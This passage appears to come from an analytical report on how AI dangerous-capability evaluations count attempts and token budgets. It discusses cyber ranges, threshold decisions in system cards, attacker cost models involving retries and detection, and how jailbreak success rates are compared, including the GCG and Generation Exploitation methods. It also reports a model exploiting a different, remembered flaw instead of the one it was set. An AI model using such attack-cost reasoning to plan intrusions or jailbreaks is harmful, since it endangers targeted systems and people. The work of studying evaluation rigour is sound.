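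Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a dangerous-capability threshold. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%.

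Individual runs were cheap. AISI's runs cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's averaged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repeating runs is what makes an evaluation expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI acknowledges that the study covered only cyber tasks, could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, and had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. The change in November 2025 looks more gradual in later data. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on the cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. But they used a loose definition of "still improving", which required a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

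### Longer tasks and harder tests

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the time people take on a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. This helps explain why success rates keep rising smoothly as budgets grow, because each increase lets agents solve a few more tasks.

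The token budget therefore strongly affects time horizons. For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May, the 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task took an expert only 12 hours.

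In that article, AISI defends using a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend, even though this understates what models can do. A constant limit makes models from different years comparable, and without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the result is a poor guide to how close a model is to a danger level.

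AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. Its average progress was still improving at the token limit. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

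In December, AISI released results for a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

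| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The headline's five-hour figure comes from a single run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long. With a 24-hour cutoff, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

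### Software tasks that gain less

Larger token budgets help more on some kinds of task than on others. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on software tasks using Claude Code. The model's score had not clearly levelled off by the 8-million-token limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. In preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed. Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks, so the model's age cannot explain the difference.

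McFadyen and colleagues found a similar levelling-off on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the average score by only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, where agents use a computer's command line, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. That budget increase was just over a third, so at the same rate a doubling would add almost 3 points.

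Both benchmarks already allowed large budgets, so there was less to gain from raising them. METR's tasks may also have been too short for the extra tokens to matter. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. By contrast, on HealthBench's medical questions, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works.

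A tester can also divide the same token budget among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the ten short runs raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. Splitting the budget helps little if each run is too short to finish the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short runs raised the score only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and they did worse than one long run until the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens.

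Even one run can contain many tries. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for expert questions. A report that gives only the number of runs leaves out these extra tries.

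### Expected cost per success

A low success rate can make a model seem harmless when each attempt costs very little. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If an average run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost is c/p. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests:

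| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

In the first example, the average cost of a success is about $224 ($3.81 per attempt / 0.017). An attacker who stopped after spending that much would still fail about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of success would take 175 attempts, or about $670.

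Failures account for nearly all of the cost. In the second example, a failed run cost about $42 on average, and an attacker should expect 23 failures before a success. Counting only the $7.15 for the successful run would understate the cost by a factor of 135. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, but an attacker's total cost also depends on how often each model fails and how long its failed runs last.

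The estimates can be very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If Irregular's figure came from such a result, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be between $190 and $38,000.

Prices also differ greatly between models. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and on The Last Ones it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars, because a task that costs $500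 today might cost $50 in a year.

### The cheapest cutoff

Expected cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token budget for each run increases. With a very small budget, almost every run stops before it can succeed. With a very large one, much of the spending goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges and suggest using the point where this cost is lowest to choose a budget.

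The cost would rise eventually even if longer runs kept producing more successes. Take AISI's illustration of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, and assume that its success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget. If every run uses its full budget, the cost in tokens is:

| Cutoff | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | 116 million |
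| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Accounting for successful runs stopping early would reduce the last figure to about 130 million tokens, but the cutoff that minimizes token use would still be around 3 million. An attacker who can restart should do so at that point, because a new run is a better use of tokens than continuing a failing one.

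This cutoff is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, because testing only at 50 million tokens would make an attack seem more than three times as expensive as it needs to be. But a tester who stopped at the cutoff here would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30%, so AISI goes too far in suggesting that the lowest point can "maximise capability estimation without overspending". When a curve covers several tasks, the easier ones can also determine its lowest point, and a tester who stopped there would miss any task that needs a longer run.

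### Attackers who can and cannot retry

Irregular argues that a success rate of 1.7% or 4% should count as "practically solved" if the cost is manageable. This is right for an attacker who has many targets and loses nothing by failing. Failed cyberattacks often leave the target unchanged, and defenders may not notice them among ordinary traffic. At a success rate of 1.7% per attempt, someone who attacked a thousand similar systems once each would break into about 17 of them for $3,810.

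The argument fails for a spy agency that needs to enter one particular system unnoticed. A failed attempt could alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a diplomatic dispute. If the first failure ends the operation, the chance of success is 1.7%, however much money the agency has. The agency would care more about the 30% success rate at 50 million tokens than about the cheapest cutoff.

Many real attackers fall between these cases. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d, and the attack ends when they do. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is

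p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1.7%, the chance is 15% if defenders notice one failure in ten, and 63% if they notice one in a hundred. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the danger even if the model and the price of tokens stay the same.

Tests that ignore detection provide little evidence about attackers who must stay hidden. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, its cyber ranges had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. A run could count as a success even if a real security team would have stopped it early.

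### Unsolved after $2 or $10,000

When a model never solves a task, Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, including on tools and human help. Suppose each attempt costs $1. A tester who gives up after spending $2 has learned very little, since a model with a 78% success rate would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. After 10,000 failures, a success rate above 0.03% is unlikely, so the expected cost per success is probably more than $3,300.

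Even $10,000 worth of failed runs is weak evidence that a model can't complete a task if every run stopped too soon. No model that AISI had tested by July 2026 completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At Opus 4.6's price, $10,000 buys nearly 1,200 runs of 10 million tokens, which could all fail, or about 117 runs of 100 million tokens, the budget at which Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows, because until then a failure at the cutoff may mean only that the run was too short.

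## Counting attempts when testing against dangerous-capability thresholds

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities has to decide whether the model has reached a threshold that calls for safeguards. The number of attempts can change that decision, and companies have used different numbers for different dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares several companies' tests and lists three counting rules for OpenAI. OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text), used a majority vote of 32 samples on multiple-choice questions about biological risks, and often allowed one attempt on tests of AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. Anthropic reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag challenges and pass@5 on a long-form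 virology test.

These rules can give very different scores. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task would score 10% with one attempt, 72% on pass@12 and 96% on pass@30. On four-choice questions, a majority vote of 32 would bring its score close to zero, because some wrong answer would be at least three times as likely as the right one. Someone comparing OpenAI's results could therefore think a model was much closer to the cyber threshold than to the self-improvement threshold when only the counting rule differed.

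### The 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since replaced many of these tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but not the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges because they had become saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

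Two of the newer cyber tests, SRE-Bench and CyScenarioBench, have results under more than one rule for counting attempts. SRE-Bench gives the model 262 compiled programs without their source code, and the model has to work out how they behave. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular ran, consists of ten long attack scenarios. The SRE-Bench figures for one attempt come from *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's article about the launch.

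| Test and counting rule | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, at least one of four | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 90% | 60% |

On both tests, Astra leads by 30 to 32 points under either rule, so the choice of rule hardly matters for comparing the two models. It matters much more for testing a model against a threshold. If the threshold were solving half of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, Sol would be above it under one rule and well below it under the other. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts the "at least once" figure is based on, which makes it hard to interpret.

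Pass@4 leaves little room for a better model to score higher on SRE-Bench. Astra failed only two of the 262 challenges on all four attempts, compared with about 31 on a single attempt.

OpenAI uses a more unusual rule for ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the judge checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. OpenAI makes five attempts and counts every sign that appears in at least one of them. If one attempt shows six signs and another shows two different ones, the model gets credit for eight, although neither attempt showed more than six. An attacker needs a single attack that works from start to finish, so this pooling can overstate partial progress.

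Astra scored 100%, so for every flaw, at least one of its five attempts fully succeeded. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra had seen some old flaws in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one and used that instead. Repeated attempts give a model more chances to do this. noze lists Astra's score as 39.0% on a version of the test limited to flaws disclosed after its training data ends.

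The Critical threshold concerns real, well-defended systems, and the most direct evidence came from two long trials under expert supervision. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the job. The experts could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into a version of a web browser after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so OpenAI asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra 12 more hours. Astra also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

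OpenAI gives no success rate for these trials, but one genuine success is enough to show that Astra can do this. A success rate would show how much an attacker should expect to spend. With 64 subagents, even one trial can include many tries.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's own set, but Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets and budgets differed between the two evaluations, so their results don't conflict. But a company that relied only on Irregular's test might have put Astra below the Critical threshold.

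### Averages, votes and refusals in biology

OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts for its biology scores, but some of them can't have come from a single attempt per question. One test has 322 virology questions, each marked entirely right or wrong, and Astra scored 55.78%. One answer per question can't produce that score, because 179 correct answers would give 55.59% and 180 would give 55.90%. A majority vote also produces one answer per question, so the score is probably an average over several attempts per question (five would fit). That would mean OpenAI has stopped using majority votes on at least this test.

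The human score used as a threshold can have its own counting rule. Another test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI set its threshold at 80%, the score from taking a group of experts' most common answer to each question. A typical expert would probably score lower, so comparing a model's individual answers with this majority vote makes the model look weaker.

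Astra answered 63.33% of these questions correctly, which is below the threshold, and refused many of them. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes because someone misusing the model might get around them, and this raised the score to 90%, above the threshold. This adjustment didn't decide the overall judgment by itself, because Astra was above the threshold on two of the other three tests even without it.

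OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement include 41 real bugs from its research experiments. The bugs had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%). OpenAI judged this to be below its threshold for High capability but did not give the number of attempts.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has based some of its recent judgments partly on comparisons with its other models. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier compared with its Opus and Mythos models. In July, it judged Claude Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

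The exact number of attempts matters less in comparisons like these, provided both models get the same number. The comparisons can still mislead if the models' ranking changes as the number of attempts grows, as it does for some base models and their versions trained with reinforcement learning.

Comparing the strongest new model with older ones can't settle the question. In September, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 for restricted use. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in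 advance. Tests that ignore rare successes are more likely to miss such a jump.

Google DeepMind has an alert threshold below its main cyber threshold, the Critical Capability Level, to give early warning. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the company's report, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists AI research, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful manipulation among the other dangers tested.

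### One attempt at AI research

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety work, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt at AI research tasks. It argued that people who use a model for research often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. Google DeepMind had also allowed one attempt on its only test of this kind, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

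If these scores were success rates and every task were equally hard, going from one attempt to eight would have about this effect, raising a 15% success rate to 73% (1 − 0.85^8 ≈ 0.73). Readers of the first report would have thought the model was poor at AI research, and readers of the second that it was fairly good.

Anthropic once planned to count a research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially without much effort. The evidence on reinforcement learning supports this reasoning, which applies regardless of how people use the model today.

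Ten attempts may be too few for this purpose. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task, ten attempts will include at least one success only 65% of the time. The tester would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

AI Lab Watch also gives examples of poor elicitation that have little to do with the number of attempts. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. METR's way of testing the older model therefore raised the score by 0.30, compared with 0.03 from switching to the newer model in Anthropic's tests.

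In the most extreme example, Meta used cyber tests to rule out dangerous abilities in one of its models. When other researchers reran the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Better elicitation can include new tools and instructions as well as more attempts, so this doesn't show how much repetition alone would have added. AI Lab Watch accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous at hacking, but Meta's test could not support that conclusion.

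### Recognising a correct output

As in code generation, pass@k overstates a model's usefulness to someone who can't tell which output is correct. If a model gives correct advice about a failed laboratory experiment 30% of the time, ten answers will include at least one correct one 97% of the time. But a novice who picks one of the ten at random will still be right only 30% of the time.

A novice could also ask many times and follow the most common answer, which requires no expertise. OpenAI's 32-sample vote imitated this. Voting works well for multiple-choice questions but is harder to apply to written instructions, because two correct sets may look quite different.

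On this view, two of the three rules OpenAI used in 2025 were reasonable. A hacker who finds the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge knows that the attack worked, so pass@12 is suitable. A novice with a biology question often can't check the answer, so a vote is more realistic. The single attempt for AI research is harder to defend, since researchers usually have the skill and equipment to check the results.

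In one test in Astra's system card, Astra had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip, and the score depended on how quickly the training reached a target. A researcher could make ten attempts, time them and keep the fastest. Fixing a bug in a large experiment is different, because the researcher may have to run the experiment again to check each proposed fix, and won't check ten if each run takes two days.

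The objection is weaker for dangerous abilities than for ordinary products. Some misusers are experts, and a novice can sometimes find the right answer by trying several in a laboratory. Anthropic's reason for counting rare successes applies whether or not today's users could recognise them. A tester can address both concerns by reporting pass@k, which shows what the model can produce, and the success rate of a realistic user who has to choose one output.

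### Deriving k from a threat model

The number of attempts in a test should match the number that a real attacker could make. Four facts mainly determine this:

- how much money the attacker has
- how much each try costs
- whether the attacker can recognise a success
- what happens after a failure

OpenAI describes possible attackers in Astra's system card, from people acting alone to state programmes. But its rule for ExploitBench follows the benchmark's own scoring, and OpenAI gives no reason for allowing four attempts on SRE-Bench.

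Suppose a group has $5,000 and a plan that depends on one difficult step. The model succeeds at this step on 2% of attempts.

Suppose first that the step is to write an attack on a known flaw in common software, and each run of the model costs $50. The group can afford 100 runs. It can test every attack on its own copy of the software, so it will recognise a success and nobody else will notice the failures. The right k is 100, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

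Now suppose the group can test its attacks only on the victim's system, and each failure has a 20% chance of getting it shut out for good. It can still afford 100 runs but will probably be shut out before it uses them all. The formula for attackers who risk detection is p / (p + (1 − p)d), where d is the chance that a failure ends the attack. Here it gives a 9% chance of success. Five attempts with no risk of being shut out would give about the same chance, so k should be about 5. When successes are rare, this equivalent k is roughly 1/d.

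Finally, suppose the step is a laboratory procedure. The model's answers cost a few cents each, and the group could collect thousands. But nobody in the group can tell good instructions from bad, and trying one set costs $1,600 in materials. The group can afford three trials, so k is 3 and the chance of success is about 6%.

| Difficult step | What limits the number of tries | Suitable k | Chance of success |
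|---|---|---|---|
| Write an attack and test it privately | The cost of running the model | 100 | 87% |
| Attack the victim's system directly | The risk of detection | About 5 | 9% |
| Carry out a laboratory procedure | The cost of checking an answer | 3 | 6% |

The group's budget and the model's single-attempt success rate are the same in all three cases. A test with pass@12 would be too strict in two of them and far too lenient in the other. If a tester made 12 attempts at writing the attack, there is a 78% chance that all 12 would fail, and the tester would then probably record the task as unsolved even though the group would have an 87% chance of success.

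Matching the number of attempts a determined attacker would make can be expensive. At $50 a run, 100 attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $200,000. Pass@100 can be estimated from fewer attempts, but the estimate depends on assumptions that matter most for the hardest tasks, where successes are rare.

The number of attackers matters too. If the model's success rate were 0.1%, one group with 100 private attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, but the chance that at least one of 20 such groups would succeed is 86%. The 86% figure is the relevant one for a public release, though not for a model that only a few vetted companies can use.

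Some plans also have several difficult steps. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with their specific problems at many points. A suitable test would apply pass@k to each step the attacker can retry, then combine the results.

This approach depends on estimates of the attacker's money, skill and risk of detection, which may be badly wrong. They would also go out of date as prices fell. If the cost of a run fell to $5, the group in the first case could afford 1,000 attempts. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could assume an attacker with little money or skill. Publishing success rates for several values of k would let outsiders replace the developer's assumptions with their own.

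### Missed dangers and false alarms

If k is too small, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. If k is too large, even weak models may reach the threshold, and the test stops being useful. This table shows the scores of three imaginary models, assuming that each has the same success rate on every task:

| Attempts per task | Weak model (1% per attempt) | Middling model (5%) | Strong model (30%) |
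|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the developer adds safeguards when a model solves half of the tasks. With one attempt, none of the models reaches the threshold. With ten, only the strong one does, and with 100, all three do. Real scores would rise more slowly because some tasks are harder than others, but the number of attempts can still determine which models reach the threshold.

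The problem at 100 attempts comes partly from keeping the 50% cutoff. A cutoff of 90% would separate the weak model from the other two. Developers therefore have to choose the number of attempts and the cutoff together. It also helps to test an older model that people have used for years without serious harm. If that model also reaches the threshold, the rule is probably too generous or the tasks are too easy.

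A false alarm can lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need. These can block legitimate work in medicine and computer security, and they take staff and computing power that the company could use elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it added for Astra takes a significant amount of computation. If every model triggers the alarm, companies may also start to ignore it.

A missed danger would usually be much worse. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

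q × M > (1 − q) × F

or, equivalently, when q is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger is above about 5%. This is a good reason to choose a larger k when the right number is uncertain. It doesn't justify unlimited attempts, because a result that every model would get says nothing about whether this one is dangerous.

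OpenAI acted on similar reasoning before Astra's release, when it tightened its security because it could not rule out Critical capability. It also counts refusals as successes in biology evaluations, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

A developer can reduce both errors by testing in two stages. The first test would allow many attempts and have a low passing score, so that it misses few dangerous models. Models that reach that score would go on to a second, slower test with realistic attackers, budgets and defences. Google DeepMind's alert threshold could serve as the first stage. This works only if the developer finishes the second test before releasing the model.

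The purpose of a test also affects which error matters more. Anthropic described one group of its hacking challenges as useful for ruling out risk, because a model would probably need to solve them consistently before it could help much with real attacks. Pass@30 suits that purpose because a model that can't solve a challenge once in 30 attempts is very unlikely to solve it consistently. Passing shows only that the company needs to look further, since a model can pass by solving the challenge just once.

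### What standards and guidelines require

Official guidance mostly leaves the number of attempts to the tester. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft guidance on using benchmark evaluations to measure model capabilities (AI 800-2), evaluators define clear objectives (Practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2). For attempts, this would mean deciding whether to measure if a model can ever do something, which needs pass@k, or how often it does, which needs an average over attempts.

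Government evaluators from several countries have agreed on what reports should include. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends "transparently documenting the methodology, including metrics, datasets, and evaluation protocols". The rule for counting attempts is clearly part of the protocol, but the recommendation is broad enough that an evaluator could overlook that rule.

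The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the threat-model approach. Companies that sign it agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. They may have to adjust, among other things, how much computation a model uses during a test. The Code sets no number of attempts, so each company has to work out how often a misuser would try. METR (2025) has published a template for company safety frameworks, with headings for adequate evaluation resources and rigorous evaluations.

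METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are more specific about selecting and repeating runs. When a tester has several versions of a model or its scaffold, "you should use the highest-performing version". The same kind of selection inflated scores on Chatbot Arena, but here it works against the company, which benefits from a low score. OpenAI did something similar on a protein-prediction test, where two versions of Astra scored 0.35 and 0.40 and OpenAI reported the higher score. Both were well below the threshold of 0.60.

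METR also allows testers to repeat a run, or count it as a success, if it failed for a "spurious" reason such as a software bug or a refusal. Under its guidelines, decisions about excluding or repeating runs "should not be used to decrease the total score". Repeating only failures raises the score. For example, if a model succeeds 30% of the time and the tester repeats a fifth of its failures, the score rises to about 34%. METR accepts this because a real user could easily fix such failures, and because it worries more about testers making a model look too weak than too strong.

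These guidelines treat large differences between runs as a warning sign. METR gives the example of a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. Its average is 3.3 and its best score is 9, so whether it looks capable would depend on which of the two the tester uses. No counting rule can correct for a broken task. Before the tester chooses a rule, METR would have them check whether the instructions were ambiguous, the software crashed or a lucky guess could earn a high score.

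McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed reporting rules in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for the chemical and biological tests in system cards. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts. To meet the minimum standard on elicitation, a report must "briefly describe sampling/generation strategies (e.g. 'Best-of-N')". For full credit, it must also give the limits on time or tokens and the sampling settings, such as temperature.

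McCaslin and colleagues expect that "mean and maximum scores will be the most informative results" in most cases. The mean shows typical behaviour, and the maximum may reveal a rare but dangerous answer. The minimum standard requires a report to give a measure of uncertainty but not the number of runs, which is required only for full credit. This is too lenient, because a maximum means little without the number of runs.

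The maximum in STREAM also differs from pass@k. If a model solves one half of a benchmark on its first run and the other half on its second, its best run scores 50% but its pass@2 is 100%. In McCaslin and colleagues' example report, an imaginary model averages 47.3% over its runs and scores 68.8% on its best one. Its pass@k could be much higher than either figure. A developer who wants to know how many dangerous tasks a persistent attacker could complete needs the results for each task as well as the best total.

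In another STREAM example, an imaginary company takes the best of five responses to each question, then generates up to three more for questions with low scores. Low-scoring questions therefore get up to eight attempts, while the rest get five. This may be a good way to find dangerous answers, but the result is neither pass@5 nor an average, and calling it "best of five" would hide the extra attempts.

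STREAM's most useful provisions for a threshold decision concern the period before testing. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the company registered those conditions in advance. If a company has to fix the passing score before testing, it should also fix the number of attempts, because a 50% score with one attempt reflects a very different level of ability from a 50% score with a hundred.

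## Comparing jailbreak success rates counted in different ways

Researchers who publish a new jailbreak usually compare its attack success rate with those of older methods. Other researchers compare success rates across models to argue that one is safer. These comparisons can be badly misleading when the two rates are based on different numbers of attempts.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they collected one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this comparison and found that picking a response with a scoring model gives only a slightly lower success rate than counting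 a request as a success if any of its responses succeeds. The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1.

A method that worked on only 0.56% of responses would score 89% if it were given 392 responses per request and all requests were equally hard. With the same number of responses, GCG might have scored anywhere from 31% to nearly 100%, depending on how its success rate varies across requests. Its 31% comes from one response per request, which can't show that variation, so no formula can convert it into a comparable figure.

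GCG might have had a higher success rate than Generation Exploitation if both had been limited to one response per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, they measured a single-response success rate of about 20%. GCG's rate was 31%, but that figure comes from a separate experiment.

The original comparison looks fairer if the budget is measured in computation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG runs the target model about 256,000 times to prepare each request, while writing a 500-token response takes 500 runs. Writing 392 responses of that length would take 196,000 runs, so the two methods used similar amounts of computation. Computation matters to an attacker who has a copy of the model and pays to run it. But a second GCG response would have added only 0.2% to the computation,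 so there was still no good reason to sample only one.

### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment, and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

They call the missing condition conceptual coherence. A published attack success rate (ASR) uses a sample of requests to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and what attackers can do, including how many times they can try. Two ASRs are worth comparing only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing.

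The other condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. The test requests must represent the harmful goals in question, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success.

Even papers that use the same name for their counting rule may fail the first condition. Some use "Top-1" to mean that a request counts if any of several attack prompts works on it. Others use it for the success rate of the single prompt that works on the most requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much this can matter. They ran one jailbreak method at 36 settings on 100 harmful requests:

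| Target model | Average over settings | Best single setting | Any of the 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

A paper could report any of these rates as the method's attack success rate. The rate in the last column also comes from 36 attempts per request instead of one, so some of the increase may come from repetition rather than from the variety of settings. Making 36 attempts per request at the best setting would show how much repetition contributes.

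The second condition fails when requests treated as harmful are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to test whether models follow their developers' usage policies. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not in two. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR without being unsafe.

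Comparisons of attack success rates between types of harm are unreliable when the requests differ in severity. A model may have a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech only because the adult-content requests were milder.

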